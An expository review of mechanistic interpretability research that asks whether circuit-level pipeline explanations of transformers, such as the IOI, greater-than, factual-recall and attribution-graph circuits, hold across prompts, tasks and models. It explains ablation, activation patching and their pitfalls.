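# Do Circuit-Level Pipeline Explanations of Transformers Generalise Across Prompts, Tasks and Models?

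## Circuits, composition and what a pipeline claim asserts

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that explains a neural network's behaviour through its internal computations, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. Much of it concerns the transformer, the architecture behind GPT-2, GPT-3 and most later language models. A transformer language model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Tokens that are more likely to come next get higher logits.

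Explanations in this field often take the form of a pipeline. Researchers choose a behaviour, search for the few internal parts that produce it, assign each part a role and describe how the parts pass intermediate results to one another. A standard example explains how GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter OpenAI model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Such accounts usually come from testing one trained model on one family of prompts. Whether they also hold for differently worded prompts, related tasks or other models is a separate question, which is hard to state without exact terms for the parts, their connections and the experiments that reveal them.

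### The residual stream, attention heads and MLP blocks

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and each layer has two sublayers: attention, then a multilayer perceptron (MLP). At every token position the model carries a vector. It starts as the embedding of the token, a learned list of numbers, and each sublayer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. At the end, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into logits. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running sum the residual stream and described it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all layers communicate through it. In symbols, if $h^{l}$ is the vector after layer $l$, then

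$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + f^{l},$$

where $a^{l}$ is what attention added and $f^{l}$ what the MLP added.

Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so a component in layer 9 can read what a component in layer 2 wrote without the layers between passing it along. The connection between them is the product of the earlier component's output weights and the later one's input weights, which measures how strongly the later one picks up what the earlier one wrote. Elhage and colleagues point out that at layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one. A circuit diagram with a few arrows is therefore already a simplification of a crowded channel that all the components share.

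An attention head moves information from one token position to another. Its query-key part sets where the head reads from. For a destination position $i$ and a source position $j$, this part computes the score $x_i^{T} W_{QK}\, x_j$, where $W_{QK} = W_Q^{T} W_K$ combines the head's query and key matrices, and a softmax turns the scores into weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one. The output-value part sets what the head moves. It writes $\sum_j A_{ij} W_{OV}\, x_j$ at position $i$, with $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. The heads in a layer (GPT-2 small has 12 per layer) run in parallel and add their outputs separately, so none of them can use another's output.

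An MLP block applies a nonlinear function to the vector at each position separately, so it moves no information between positions. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of the models they analysed because they had no way to understand them. They called this a major weakness, since MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. In circuit work, a "component" is usually one attention head or one whole MLP block.

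### Composition, with the induction head as the example

Composition is what happens when a later component reads what an earlier one wrote. A head has three inputs, so there are three ways for an earlier head $h_1$ to feed a later head $h_2$, and each has its own product of weight matrices:

| Type | What the earlier head changes | Weight product |
|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | the query: what the destination position searches for | $(W_{QK}^{h_2})^{T} W_{OV}^{h_1}$ |
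| K-composition | the key: what the source position offers as a match | $W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}$ |
| V-composition | the value: what the later head carries across | $W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}$ |

Elhage and colleagues measured composition in a trained model by dividing the Frobenius norm of each product (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) by the norms of its two factor matrices, then subtracting the value expected for random matrices of the same shape. A high score means that the later head reads from the part of the stream that the earlier head writes to.

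Their example was a two-layer model with attention only. Suppose that the text contains the name "Dursley", which the model cuts into "D", "urs" and "ley", and that a later sentence has just reached "D" again. The model should predict "urs", and it gets there in three steps:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at the position of "urs" attends one place back and writes there a record that the preceding token was "D".
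2. In the second layer, another head forms a query from the current "D". Its keys depend on the records that the first head left, so the key that matches belongs to "urs", the token that came after "D" last time. This is K-composition.
3. The output-value part of the second head copies the token that it attends to, which raises the logit of "urs".

The second head is the induction head. A one-layer model of this kind cannot contain one, because the second step needs the result of the first. Elhage and colleagues tested this account on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics don't help. The heads still attended to the right positions.

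Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested the dependence more directly. They changed the architecture so that each head could mix the current token's key with the previous token's key, which supplies what the previous-token head normally provides. With this change, one-layer models acquired strong in-context learning (the tendency to predict later tokens better as the context grows), which they otherwise did not. The experiment is persuasive because it replaces one stage of the pipeline with an equivalent and lets the rest form in training. The evidence is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers and ran more than 50,000 head ablations, but they ran none on their full-scale models and describe their evidence there as correlational.

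Unlike the other two kinds of composition, V-composition makes two heads behave like one "virtual head", because the second head moves information that the first has already moved. The virtual head has attention pattern $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$ and output-value matrix $W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}$. In principle, a head that finds subjects and a head that finds previous clauses could combine to retrieve "the subject of the previous clause". Elhage and colleagues found that virtual heads contributed little in their two-layer model, and guessed that larger models might use them more.

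### Sequential, parallel and hierarchical arrangements

Query, key and value describe single connections. A pipeline explanation also describes how whole steps fit together, and there are three arrangements to distinguish.

Composition is sequential when a later component uses what an earlier one computed, as the induction head uses the previous-token head's output. An MLP can use an attention head's output in the same way. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) looked for "next-token neurons" in GPT-2 and Pythia (a family of open models). These are single MLP neurons whose output promotes one particular token. They then looked for the earlier heads that activate these neurons. For one neuron that promotes "as", they found a head that activates it in phrases such as "as early as" and "as high as" but not in "such as".

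Composition is parallel when several components contribute to the same result and none depends on another. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny attention-only transformers on a symbolic version of IOI with six names and found both parallel and sequential solutions. The parallel solution, a single layer with two heads, reached perfect accuracy. One head writes roughly the sum of the two names (correct + incorrect) and the other roughly their difference (correct − incorrect), so the wrong name mostly cancels when the residual stream adds the outputs. A model with two layers of one head each solved the task sequentially. Cutting Q-composition reduced its accuracy by about 100%, cutting V-composition by about 93%, and cutting K-composition by about 27%. So even a task this small does not determine the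 arrangement by itself.

Composition is hierarchical when a group of components acts as one unit inside a larger circuit. The previous-token head and the induction head may form such a unit, because a larger circuit could use "find what followed this token last time" as a single step, regardless of how the two heads carry it out. A hierarchical claim requires that the rest of the circuit depend on the group only through its output, so that replacing that output with an equivalent group's would change nothing downstream.

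### Sixteen million routes

Explaining a behaviour with a pipeline of four or five stages is a strong claim, because it implies that a tiny fraction of the possible routes through the model accounts for nearly all of the behaviour in question. GPT-2 small has 24 sublayers, and the residual stream lets a signal pass through or skip each one, so there are $2^{24}$ routes from the embedding to the logits, about 16.8 million. If a route must also specify which head it passes through, each attention sublayer offers 13 options (12 heads or none) and each MLP two, which gives $26^{12}$ routes, nearly $10^{17}$.

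These figures count routes, and the 16.8 million routes do not make separate contributions that add up to the output. An attention-only model comes close to this. If its attention patterns are held fixed and layer normalisation (a rescaling step before each sublayer) is left aside, multiplying out the layers gives the logits as an exact sum with one term per path. This is the "path expansion" of Elhage and colleagues. MLPs prevent such a decomposition because their activation functions are nonlinear. An MLP's response to two inputs together is generally not the sum of its responses to each, so there is no unique way to divide that response among the routes that led into it. Attention patterns also change when their inputs do. Researchers therefore have to intervene on the model to find the important routes.

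### Intervening on a model

The crudest intervention is ablation, which means removing a component to see how much worse the model performs. Researchers can do this by replacing the component's output with zeros, its average over a dataset, or its value on another input. They usually measure the effect as a change in logit difference, which is the score of the correct token minus the score of a chosen wrong one. For IOI, that is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

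Activation patching is the more controlled version. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while replacing one activation with its saved counterpart. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark. The choice of the second prompt determines what the experiment can find. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would locate the parts that track the language of the text, but would miss the parts that recall where a landmark is, which both prompts may share.

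The direction of patching also matters. Copying activations from a clean run into a corrupted one (denoising) tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying from a corrupted run into a clean one (noising) tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can give different results, using a circuit in which components A and B feed a third, C. If C needs both A and B (an AND gate), restoring either alone has no effect, while corrupting either breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one of them (an OR gate), restoring either is enough, and corrupting either alone has no effect. A researcher who runs only one kind of experiment will therefore miss components in one of the two cases.

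Ordinary patching changes everything downstream of the patched component. Path patching changes only what one component receives from another, so it can test a single edge. It can also distinguish two structures that otherwise look alike. In the first, A affects the output only through B. In the second, A affects the output directly, and B takes A's signal as input and boosts or dampens it.

Once a researcher has a candidate circuit, the usual overall score is faithfulness: how much of the full model's behaviour the circuit reproduces when everything outside it is ablated. A common form, with $m$ for the chosen metric, is

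$$F = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{everything ablated})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{everything ablated})}.$$

If the logit difference is 4 for the full model, 3.4 for the circuit alone and 0 with everything ablated, $F$ is 0.85. $F$ evaluates the choice of components but doesn't test whether the researcher has labelled their roles correctly. Because $m$ is usually an average over prompts, a circuit that overshoots on some prompts and undershoots on others can still score well.

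Automated methods now do much of the searching for circuits. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, which works backwards from the model's output. At each component, it replaces incoming edges one at a time with their values on a corrupted prompt, and deletes an edge if the output distribution then differs from the full model's by less than a set threshold. On a task where GPT-2 small must complete a year with a later one ("The war lasted from 1517 to 15"), ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had found. ACDC needs a separate run of the model for each edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids this by estimating each edge's effect. It multiplies the change in each activation between the clean and corrupted prompts by the gradient of the metric, which scores all edges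 with two forward passes and one backward pass. A gradient at a single point can mislead where the metric is locally flat, so a variant called EAP-IG (for integrated gradients) averages gradients at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs.

Each of these methods influences which circuit is found. Conmy and colleagues found that the recovered circuits were very sensitive to the choice of corrupted prompts. On two small transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC did poorly with corrupted activations but recovered the true circuit perfectly with zero activations. Two studies that report different circuits may therefore differ only in method, which complicates every comparison between prompts or models.

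### What ablation can and cannot reveal: a worked example

Suppose that a model completes some prompt with a logit difference of 4, and that components A and B together account for 3 of it. Other parts of the model supply the remaining 1. Three arrangements of A and B give three patterns of loss:

| Arrangement | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: A feeds B, B feeds the output | 3 | 3 | 3 |
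| Independent and parallel | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Redundant: either nearly suffices | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3 |

In a chain, removing A leaves B with nothing to pass on, so removing either component eliminates the whole effect and removing the other does no further damage. If the contributions are independent, the damage from removing both is the sum of the damage from removing each. If the components are redundant, either can do the job without the other, so removing only one does almost no damage. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness* uses much the same three-way division, into AND, ADDER and OR gates. A hierarchical group can also be detected, but this takes an extra experiment. If A and B form a unit whose output leaves through B, then corrupting B's output alone should damage the larger circuit as much as corrupting both, and restoring B's output alone should repair it.

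Automated searches go wrong on the redundant row. Suppose a search deletes any component whose removal causes a loss of less than 0.5. If it tries A first, the loss is only 0.2, so it deletes A. Removing B would then cause a further loss of 2.8, so it keeps B. Had it tried B first, it would have kept A instead. Either way, the resulting circuit is faithful but missing one component, and the search order determines which. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) attributes the incompleteness of discovered circuits to such OR gates, which standard methods often detect only in part, and proposes combining noising with denoising to detect them.

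It is tempting to read the table backwards, from the losses to the arrangement. Several things can go wrong.

The chain pattern does not show that A feeds B. If A and B run in parallel and a later component needs both, the losses are again 3, 3 and 3. To tell the two cases apart, one has to corrupt only the edge from A to B. The loss is then 3 in the chain and 0 in the parallel arrangement.

Nonlinearity can make one arrangement of components look like another under ablation. Suppose A and B each add 2.8 to a quantity that saturates at 3. Removing one reduces the total by only 0.2, while removing both reduces it by 3. This looks like redundancy, although neither component reacts to the loss of the other. Suppose instead that each adds 3, and only the amount above 3 affects the output. Removing either one then eliminates the full effect of 3, so two independent additive components look like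 a chain. Both effects could easily arise in real transformers. Olsson and colleagues warn that when two heads do similar work and layer normalisation rescales the residual stream afterwards, ablation can mask the importance of each. Later components can also compensate for a missing one, an effect known as self-repair.

Averaging over prompts can also mislead. Suppose only A contributes on half of the prompts and only B on the other half. The average losses from removing A, B and both are then 1.5, 1.5 and 3, which is the parallel pattern, even though the two never work in parallel on any single prompt. Neo and colleagues report a similar case in GPT-2 Large, where a neuron that promotes "number" is associated with one head for rankings ("peaked at number one") and a different one for identifiers ("passport number").

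Training does not prepare the later layers for an ablated head whose output is all zeros, or an average that no actual sentence produces. A loss of 3 may therefore mean that the component carried information worth 3, or that the replacement disrupted later components. Conmy and colleagues credit Chan and colleagues (2022) with the argument that zeros and averages take the model too far from activations it could actually produce, which favours substituting activations from another real input. Heimersheim and Nanda also recommend such substitutes, and list as a secondary advantage that they tend to keep the model closer to its normal range. The three signatures are good reasons to suspect an arrangement, but establishing one takes further tests on individual edges and on what those edges carry.

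### Five claims in one

A typical finding is that "a previous-token head feeds an induction head, which copies the token that came next last time". This sentence contains five claims when it is used to explain how transformers continue repeated text, and any of them can be false even if others are true.

1. Stable roles: each component does the job its name describes whenever the behaviour occurs.
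2. Stated wiring: each component's output reaches the components that the diagram shows, and makes a difference there.
3. Stated order: the model computes the intermediate results in the sequence given.
4. Validity across prompts: all this holds for the behaviour in general, beyond the sentences used to find it.
5. Validity across models: other transformers do it the same way.

Attention heads are often named for their behaviour on narrow tests. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two measurements on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and it must raise that token's logit. In a 40-layer model, they found a head that meets this definition but also works across translations. Given the same sentence in English, French and German, it attends from each word to the translation of the next word in an earlier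 version. Describing this head as one that copies repeated text is accurate but leaves out much of what it does. A head can also be inactive on prompts where its label would lead one to expect activity.

Wiring is easy to get wrong even in the smallest models. Elhage and colleagues' original diagram of their two-layer model showed only one first-layer head, the previous-token head, feeding the induction heads. They later found a bug in the code behind the diagram, and the corrected version shows that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The correction did not change the role of the induction heads or the importance of the previous-token head.

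A claim about the order of steps is a claim about intermediate results. That order can differ between induction heads that play the same role and pass the same behavioural test. In the models Elhage and colleagues studied, the shift by one place comes first (the previous-token head) and the match comes second (the induction head's query and key). Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of another mechanism in GPT-2, where an earlier head first finds the previous copy of the current token and brings its position back. The induction head then moves that position forward by one through Q-composition and attends to the result. In this mechanism, the match comes before the shift, and the connection runs through the query instead of the key.

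Heimersheim and Nanda state that patching does not support claims about behaviour outside the prompt distribution used. A circuit found on one sentence template has been shown only for that template. They recommend narrow variations for finding a circuit and a wide distribution for confirming it. A study that uses only narrow variations has not yet tested whether its circuit is valid across prompts, however high its faithfulness score.

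The field calls validity across models universality, which Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) define in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* as the extent to which similar features and circuits form across different models and tasks. If circuits are not universal, researchers have to start afresh with every model and task. Whether they are depends on what "similar" means. It can mean the same roles, the same roles with the same wiring, or the same sequence of intermediate results, whichever components compute them. It cannot mean the same head numbers, because shuffling the heads within a layer leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. The induction heads of GPT-2 and those of small attention-only models are the same mechanism if only their roles have to match, but not by the other two standards, on the evidence of Olsson and colleagues.

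## Circuits traced in single models

### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

The IOI prompt has the best-known pipeline explanation. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced GPT-2 small's answer to 26 of its 144 attention heads, sorted these into seven classes and worked out what each class passes on. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The mean logit difference was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

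These figures compare only two names. The correct name had a mean probability of 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for GPT-2 small on a new run of the task. Wang and colleagues ablated a head by replacing its output with its average over sentences from the same template that contain three unrelated names. That average keeps what these sentences share, including their grammar, but loses the information about which name appears twice. The circuit therefore explains how the model chooses between Mary and John, but not why it produces a name at all.

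Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards. Path patching first located the heads that change the logits directly, then the heads that feed those, and so on. In the order in which the model runs them, the steps are:

1. Detecting the repeat. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Induction heads get there by a longer route: with the help of previous-token heads, they attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first.
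2. Carrying the result to the end. Four S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 (S stands for the subject, John) are active at the final "to". They attend mostly to the second "John", move what the earlier heads wrote there, and write it into the queries of the name movers.
3. Copying the remaining name. Three name-mover heads in layers 9 and 10 attend from the final "to" to names earlier in the sentence. The S-inhibition signal turns them away from "John", so they attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

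The last two of the seven classes are negative name movers and backup name movers. Negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to, and Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges against confident mistakes. Backup name movers copy the answer only when researchers knock out the regular name movers.

The pipeline contains all three kinds of composition. Previous-token heads change the keys of the induction heads, induction and duplicate-token heads supply the values that the S-inhibition heads move, and S-inhibition heads change the queries of the name movers. The pipeline is also partly parallel, because duplicate-token and induction heads do the same job.

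The evidence for the roles is strongest for the name movers. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues multiplied the residual stream at a name by a head's output-value matrix and the unembedding matrix to get logits. The original name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time for all three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

They also tested whether the early duplicate-token and induction heads send the S-inhibition heads the repeated name itself or a pointer to where it first occurred. They took these early heads' outputs from sentences in which the pointer would be wrong, and patched them in. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves did. Patching in outputs from sentences with a different name in the same place had less than 8% of that effect. So the early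 heads mainly send a position. Testing what an edge carries is much more informative than showing that the edge matters.

Other parts of the account are less well supported. Wang and colleagues did not have time to check the weights to confirm how the duplicate-token and induction heads work, and they could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. On repeated text, an induction head would normally promote "went" after the second "John". Here, later heads instead use its output as a pointer, and Wang and colleagues did not investigate how this works.

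MLPs have no role in the pipeline, although the model needs them. Wang and colleagues left them intact throughout. Removing any single MLP except the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together destroyed the model's ability to do the task.

With every other head ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. A smaller circuit, without the negative and backup name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's score, which is closer than the 26-head circuit's gap of 0.46. Faithfulness alone would therefore favour the smaller circuit, even though it leaves out heads that the model can use. Wang and colleagues added a test of completeness for this reason. Remove the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit $C$ and from the model $M$, and compare the average logit differences $F$ that remain:

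$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|.$$

If the circuit contains everything the model uses, damaging the same set of heads $K$ in the circuit and in the full model should have the same effect on both. The gap between them was small when $K$ was a random set of heads or a whole class. But a greedy search for the worst cases found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. Most of these sets mix heads from several classes and have no obvious interpretation. The pipeline describes the undamaged model well on average, but some damage makes the circuit and the model behave like different mechanisms.

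### Greater-than: attention heads that feed MLPs

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied a task that the same model performs mainly with its MLPs. The prompt is a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and any two-digit ending above 32 is valid. The model's score, the total probability of valid endings minus that of invalid ones, was 81.7% over 10,000 prompts. For path patching, they used copies of the prompts in which the start year ends in "01". A component that receives this input promotes years after 1701, so it promotes some invalid endings whenever the real start year is later.

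The circuit has two stages. First, attention heads in layers 5 to 9 attend from the end of the sentence to the start year and copy it to the end. Hanna and colleagues checked this with the "logit lens", which multiplies a component's output by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it promotes. These heads most strongly promote the start year itself, here "32", which would be a wrong answer. MLPs 8 to 11 then use the copied year to promote later ones. MLPs 9 and 10 promote the years above the start year, while MLP 11 promotes roughly the next 50, which limits the predicted length of the war.

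The MLPs also feed one another. Patching the route from an MLP straight to the logits, and separately its routes through later MLPs, gave these losses in performance:

| MLP | Direct route patched | Routes through later MLPs patched |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |

MLP 8 is mostly an early stage and MLP 10 mostly a final one, but MLP 9 is both. The MLPs form neither a simple chain nor a set of independent contributors, and a diagram with one arrow per step would miss MLP 9's two roles.

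When only the circuit's paths received the real prompts and the rest of the model received the "01" versions, the score was 72.7%, and Hanna and colleagues report a recovery of 89.5%. When the inputs were swapped, so that everything except the circuit received the real prompts, the score fell to −36.6%. These results strongly support the choice of components, but how the components carry out the comparison is less certain.

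One difficulty is that the operation is spread across many neurons. None of the 3,072 neurons in MLP 10 can compute greater-than alone, because each always promotes the same pattern of tokens, more or less strongly, while the correct pattern changes with the start year. The ten most important neurons together produce a rough version of greater-than, and adding more sharpens it. It is also unclear in what form the heads pass on the year. The inputs to the MLPs place the years in order along a curve, but ablating the dimensions that hold this curve barely affected performance, even though such an ordering seems well suited to comparison. Erasing all the linearly readable information about the year from the heads' outputs only lowered the score from 81.7% to 64.7%. Much of what the MLPs use must therefore reach them in some other form.

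### Factual recall as a chain and as a sum

Given "The Space Needle is located in the city of", a language model can answer "Seattle". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) argued that MLPs in the middle layers store such facts. They used causal interventions to find the activations that matter most for the answer, and these pointed to the middle-layer MLPs at the tokens of the subject ("Space Needle"). They then tested this location by editing it with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats one of an MLP's weight matrices as a memory that maps keys (subjects) to values (what the model recalls about them), and changes the matrix just enough to replace one value. The edited facts carried over to other phrasings and remained specific to the subject.

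*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023) describes factual recall as a sequence of three steps. Early MLPs enrich the representation at the subject's last token with many facts about the subject. Information about the relation ("is located in the city of") moves to the end of the prompt. Attention heads there then extract the relevant attribute from the enriched subject representation.

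A successful edit is weaker evidence than it seems that the model stores the fact at the edited location. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) cites work by Hase and colleagues showing that the locations identified by activation patching are not always the best places to edit. An edit could succeed at a layer because later layers use that layer's output, even if the model doesn't normally store the fact there. The location may also vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds that early MLPs play the key role in GPT-type models, while attention matters more in models based on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models.

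*Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai et al., 2024) found several separate mechanisms whose contributions add up to the answer. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", one contribution might raise the logits of everything associated with the Colosseum, such as "Rome" and "Italy", while another raises the logits of all country names. Neither would be enough alone, but both raise the logit of "Italy". Chughtai and colleagues call this the additive motif. They suggest that earlier studies missed some of the mechanisms by looking at too narrow a set of cases, although the paper's own dataset was also small.

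The two accounts are largely compatible, since a model could enrich the subject's representation in early layers and then read it out through several heads whose outputs add up. They differ in what they predict for ablation at the final stage. Removing a single extraction step should remove the whole answer, whereas removing one of several independent contributions should remove only that contribution's share of the support for the answer. The staged account also does not include a contribution that promotes every country regardless of the subject, even though such a contribution can decide whether "Italy" scores higher than "Rome".

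### Arithmetic and smaller units of analysis

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) found that language models add numbers using a "bag of heuristics" rather than the algorithm children learn at school, which adds the last digits, carries, and moves on to the next digits. Individual neurons respond to simple patterns in the numbers and promote answers that fit. One neuron in layer 30, for example, responds when the result lies between 4 and 6, and the number tokens it promotes most are "5", "005" and "05". The contributions of many such neurons add up, and the correct answer gets the largest total.

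Such an explanation needs smaller parts than heads and MLP blocks. Neurons are smaller, but many respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label. A transcoder avoids this problem because it is trained to approximate an MLP's input-output behaviour using a large set of units, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a word, a topic or a property of a number. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used transcoders to trace circuits through MLPs, including the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small.

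### How attribution graphs work

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this idea into a method for explaining a model's answer to a single prompt. They worked at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, and used what they call a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If $a^{\ell'}$ is the vector of feature activations at layer $\ell'$, the reconstructed output of the MLP at layer $\ell$ is

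$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

Putting these reconstructions in place of all the MLPs gives a replacement model. It is only an approximation. In an 18-layer research model, the best version chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. (The test left out easy tokens that the original predicted with high confidence.)

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They add an error term wherever the reconstruction differs from the true MLP output, and they fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original model. The error terms force the outputs to match exactly, so the match is not evidence that the features compute the output in the same way as the original model.

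In exchange, the effects of features on one another become linear and easy to calculate. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up the connections between the two through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. The input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges. Error terms also appear as nodes, but they have no incoming edges and no interpretation, so any path that leads back to one stops there.

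The full graph can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the answer. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. They then group related features by hand into "supernodes", such as three features that all respond to the word "digital". They tried clustering the features automatically, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* quotes an estimate of about two hours of expert work per prompt. A related paper, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), proposes a way to automate the grouping.

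Grouping features into supernodes involves judgement, so a researcher who expects a two-step explanation may find features that fit each step and leave out the rest. The main safeguard is to intervene on the original model by suppressing or replacing a supernode's features and checking whether other features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from October 2024. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It could have inferred "Texas" first or memorised a connection between Dallas and Austin.

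The graph contains the two-step route, in which "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and these combine with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". Suppressing the "Dallas" features in the original model weakened the "Texas" features but left the "say a capital" features largely unaffected, and the model then named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features produced completions that were not capitals.

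In the most convincing experiment, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the intermediate result by substituting "California" features from a prompt about Oakland for the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt. The model then answered "Sacramento". This would not have worked if nothing downstream used the "Texas" features. Substituting features that did not stand for a US state required much stronger activations, so the later step may be specific to states and their capitals, and less like a general rule for finding capitals.

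The graph also has edges from "Dallas" features straight to "Austin" features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that two-step reasoning and a shortcut coexist on this prompt. *Applying network motif analysis to transformer attribution*, a forum post, finds the same pattern in attribution graphs much more generally, with one node influencing another both directly and through a third. A chain drawn as "Dallas → Texas → Austin" therefore accurately shows one route to the answer but omits the other. Measuring the shortcut's share would require suppressing "Dallas" while holding "Texas" fixed.

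Parallel routes are common in these graphs. For "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues found one route in the 18-layer model from "Michael Jordan" to basketball, and another from "plays" and "sport" to sports in general. Suppressing the features at the start of either route affected the answer strongly and the other route less. These parallel routes are an example of the additive motif, found here with a different method and supported by interventions.

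Claude 3.5 Haiku also adds 36 and 59 along parallel routes. One route estimates the sum at around 92. Another works out the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair, which promotes answers ending in 5. Together, the two routes give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, which does not match the graph.

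The pair features are necessary for a mathematical reason. Before its activation threshold, a feature's input $f(x, y)$ is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, so

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4).$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active for both 1+4 and 2+3, which makes the left side positive. At least one term on the right must then also be positive, so the feature would also respond to 1+3 or 2+4. Therefore, no feature can detect a sum in one step. The model needs an intermediate step, so each parallel route is itself a short sequence.

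The intervention results mostly fit this account. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features changed the answer to 98, which keeps the tens digit and takes the last digit of 9+9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, but it gave 91. Features are also only one way to describe the computation. Ameisen and colleagues note that Kantamneni and Tegmark, starting from how models represent numbers, arrived at an algorithm that separately calculates the answer's remainders after division by numbers such as 2, 5, 10 and 100, then combines them. The two descriptions have largely the same parallel structure but divide it into different parts.

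### Why a clean graph may be wrong

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They drew their published examples from that quarter and call them a biased sample. They add that even a successful graph captures only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. So how common tidy pipelines are among published graphs is a poor guide to how common they are in the model.

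Because attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, they show what information a head moves but not why it attends where it does. They would therefore omit the central step of the IOI circuit, where S-inhibition heads change the queries of the name movers. A graph might show "Mary" being moved to the output without showing why the heads attended to "Mary" rather than "John". Lindsey and colleagues had the same problem when they studied how the model finds the opposite of "small". A key interaction between the "antonym" and "large" features seemed to work by changing attention, which the graph could not show. Later extensions of the method also decompose attention scores, which reveals some of these steps.

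*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) criticises the cross-layer transcoder itself, using a small Boolean model whose true circuit is known. The transcoder can replace the model's multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations. The output is still correct, but the explanation misdescribes how the model computed it.

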